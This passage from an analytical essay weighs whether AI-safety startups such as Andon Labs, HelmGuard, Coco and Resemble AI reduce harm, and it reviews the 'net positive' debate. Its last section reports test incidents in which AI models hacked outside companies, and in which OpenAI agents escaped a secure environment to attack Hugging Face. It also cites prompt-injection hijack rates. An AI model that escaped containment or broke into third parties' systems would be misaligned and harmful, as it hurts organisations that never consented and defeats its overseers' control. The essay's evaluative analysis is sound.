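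Andon's work also helps developers make more capable agents. Its report on Opus 4.8 lists the model's weaknesses as a trader, including poor negotiation, high prices and a machine that was often mostly empty. The report also offers a possible explanation, which is that at the highest reasoning setting the model wrote about five times as much reasoning as Opus 4.7, so it had to condense its record of earlier events more than twice as often and may have lost more details. A developer could use these findings to build a more profitable agent without making it more honest.

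Andon has therefore reached the use grade and may have reached the decision grade. Petersson acknowledges that when a problem lies far in the future, it is very hard to know whether a company has made something people want. It is even harder to know whether the product will prevent anything.

### Agents, break-ins and false voices

Less is public about what other accelerator graduates' products achieve. HelmGuard, the agent-monitoring company from Entrepreneurs First, has customers in four industries, which is evidence that its product is used. But its warnings prevent incidents only if someone acts on them, and there is no known count of prevented incidents or independent test of the product.

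Coco, from the Australian accelerator Startmate, depends less on people reacting in time, because its software can block an agent's payment by itself. That also makes its effect easier to measure. A customer could let Coco block suspicious payments for a random half of its agents and only record them for the rest, then compare the losses. Neither Coco nor Startmate has publicised such a trial. Several companies now sell agent oversight, so to reduce risk overall, Coco would also have to outperform what its customers would otherwise have bought.

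Asymmetric Security, another Entrepreneurs First company, investigates break-ins after they happen. Finding out how the criminals got in and whether they still have access can reduce later harm. Its main contribution may come from its low price, which protects small firms that couldn't otherwise afford an investigation. Large firms may only save money. Comparing repeat break-ins at its clients with those at similar firms would show how much its work helps, and the insurers who send it customers may already have much of the data.

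Resemble AI, from Snowflake's accelerator, sells tools that detect synthetic voices and video. A detector can score well in a test and still be difficult to use. Suppose a bank receives a million calls, of which 100 use a fake voice. The detector catches 95 of the fakes but also flags 1% of the genuine callers, about 10,000 people. Fewer than 1% of the flagged calls are fake. The bank can't block everyone it flags without angering customers, so the detector's benefit depends on a quick second check, such as calling back on a known number.

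Resemble AI also sells tools for making synthetic voices. If fraudsters used them, the resulting harm would have to be subtracted from the harm its detector prevented. The company could limit misuse by checking who its customers are, and its experience of making fake voices presumably helps it detect them. The net effect isn't public.

Neither Clifford nor Fifty Years has named a company from their safety tracks that works on pandemic defence, so there is no example to examine. Such a company could produce unusually good evidence. For example, if it tested sewage for viruses, it could compare the date of each warning with the date hospitals noticed the outbreak, and check whether health officials acted in between.

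| Company | Evidence of use | Known effect on decisions or harm | Likely substitute | Possible added harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Andon Labs** | Anthropic, Google and OpenAI's chief executive cite its tests | Possible influence on the training of Opus 4.8 | Later tests by other researchers | Helps developers build more capable agents |
| **HelmGuard** | Customers in four industries | None published | Other monitoring tools | Customers may run more agents |
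| **Coco** | None published | None published | Permission checks and other guardrails | Customers may run more agents |
| **Asymmetric Security** | Insurers have sent it customers | None published | Dearer investigators, or none | Its training scenarios could teach models skills useful for attack |
| **Resemble AI** | A place in Snowflake's accelerator, but no named customers | None published | Other detectors; a call back | Fraudsters may use its voice tools |

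### The dispute over "net positive" startups

Some people in AI safety doubt that better evidence would support the case for many of these companies, because they think the companies often do more harm than good. The argument intensified in April 2025, when former staff of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, launched Mechanize. The startup planned to build simulated workplaces for training and testing AI agents, and eventually to automate all work. Some people who had valued Epoch's research objected that its former staff were now speeding up AI development.

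The news prompted Jacques Thibodeau's *What Makes an AI Startup “Net Positive” for Safety?* (2025). Thibodeau was building Coordinal Research, which aimed to automate safety research, and had gone back and forth on the title's question for three years. He wrote that he got opposite verdicts on the same company, sometimes from the same person a month apart. Critics told him that a company selling evaluations was doing the developers' work for them, and that automating research was just another way of advancing AI. He had recently been turning Coordinal into a nonprofit.

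The homework objection applies to Andon Labs. A simulated business that scores an agent can also be used to train it, and Thibodeau asked whether environments for training agents might be harmful whatever the founder intended. The few published results don't settle this. Opus 4.8 became more honest and less profitable, which suggests that Anthropic didn't aim only for a higher score. If Altman's description is right, GPT-5.5 won its round while behaving well, so a model can be honest without scoring much lower. Altman evidently thought its clean tactics were worth boasting about. If other developers start competing on conduct as well as profit, publishing results for both will improve safety more than publishing profit alone.

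Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that almost all startups are good for the world and that only a small group does serious harm, mainly by trying to build very powerful AI or by accelerating AI research. But he thinks people in AI safety are unusually likely to join that group, because they expect powerful AI before most investors do and so have an advantage in making money from it. This is a good reason to be wary of a founder's safety credentials, since believing that powerful AI is coming can lead someone to build either defenses against it or the AI itself.

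Another commenter argued that for-profit companies founded by safety-conscious people to build the most advanced general models had all done more harm than good. The commenter had first said this of every for-profit with such founders, but decided that was too general and accepted that narrow products with almost no chance of accelerating those models are probably beneficial. HelmGuard, Coco and Asymmetric Security would mostly meet that standard, while Andon Labs would be a less clear case because it works directly with the leading developers. Thibodeau named Haize Labs and Gray Swan, which work on making models harder to manipulate, as companies doing good work.

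A safety product can also speed up the use of AI by making customers more comfortable with it. This effect can easily matter, and in the monitoring example it removed most of the benefit. How much it matters depends on how much extra use the product causes. If companies were going to deploy agents anyway because their competitors had, oversight would mostly reduce harm. Some commenters also worried that any successful AI startup attracts investment to the whole industry. That effect is probably tiny for one small security company, given how much money the industry already attracts.

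The third complaint is that a safety label can reassure people without protecting them. One commenter exempted interpretability tools, but only those shown to help people understand a model rather than just think they do. The same problem arises when companies pay their own evaluators. Anthropic is directly paying the consulting firm Accenture to be its first embedded evaluator, meaning an outside organisation that examines safety from inside the company. The two firms already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the laboratories they assess.

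Commercial ties don't always make test results more favorable to a partner. Gray Swan, a startup with no confirmed accelerator link, says it pays for its own public assessments and controls the conclusions. It recently introduced 12 safety tests developed with Nvidia. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that an Nvidia model still did worst in Gray Swan's tests of whether hidden instructions can hijack a model, with a 94.3% chance of compromise across 15 attacks. Gemini 4 Argon did best, at 2.3%. Buyers can use figures like these to choose a safer model, but they can't yet tell whether Gray Swan's testing has made any model safer.

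Commenters also proposed changing founders' incentives. One suggested that a startup could sell someone an option to buy it for a billion dollars, so that its owners would gain nothing from making it worth more. Another replied that OpenAI's cap on investors' profits hadn't worked. The first answered that this cap, set at 100 times the investment, had encouraged investors to pursue returns at least that large. The option would remove that temptation, but it would also put off venture funds and wouldn't make a company worth less than a billion dollars any safer.

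### When a safety test causes the harm

In August 2026 Meta disclosed that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during a cybersecurity test. Meta blamed Irregular, a commercial testing firm with no known link to a general accelerator, for a misconfiguration that gave the model internet access. The model then exploited a security flaw in an outside service. CTV News reported that Meta was still investigating.

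Irregular described the incident as "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed the week before, Gold reported for CNN. Anthropic's review of its own tests had found that Claude models hacked three organisations, according to Fortune (2026). Irregular also said that its model hadn't escaped from a secure environment or carried out a sophisticated attack, according to IBM. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, had escaped from a secure environment when they attacked Hugging Face. In Irregular's account, the model had been instructed to hack and used access that someone had left open.

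The intrusions show that a safety product can harm people who never agreed to take part. They aren't evidence that the same models would attack a company during ordinary work, because the testers had given the models offensive goals and reduced their normal safeguards. The tests may still have been worth running, since developers need to know how well their models can hack before criminals find out. But the intrusions, and the time the affected companies spent on repairs, are harms to weigh against that benefit.

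Developers can't avoid this kind of error just by hiring an outside specialist. OODA Loop's *Meta AI Model Hacked Outside Company, Adding to Concerns Over Rogue Bots* notes that the same test was also behind some of the earlier incidents. When several developers rely on one testing firm, a single bad setting can expose the public to all of their models. Having many customers, normally a point in a testing startup's favour, therefore also increases the harm each mistake can do.
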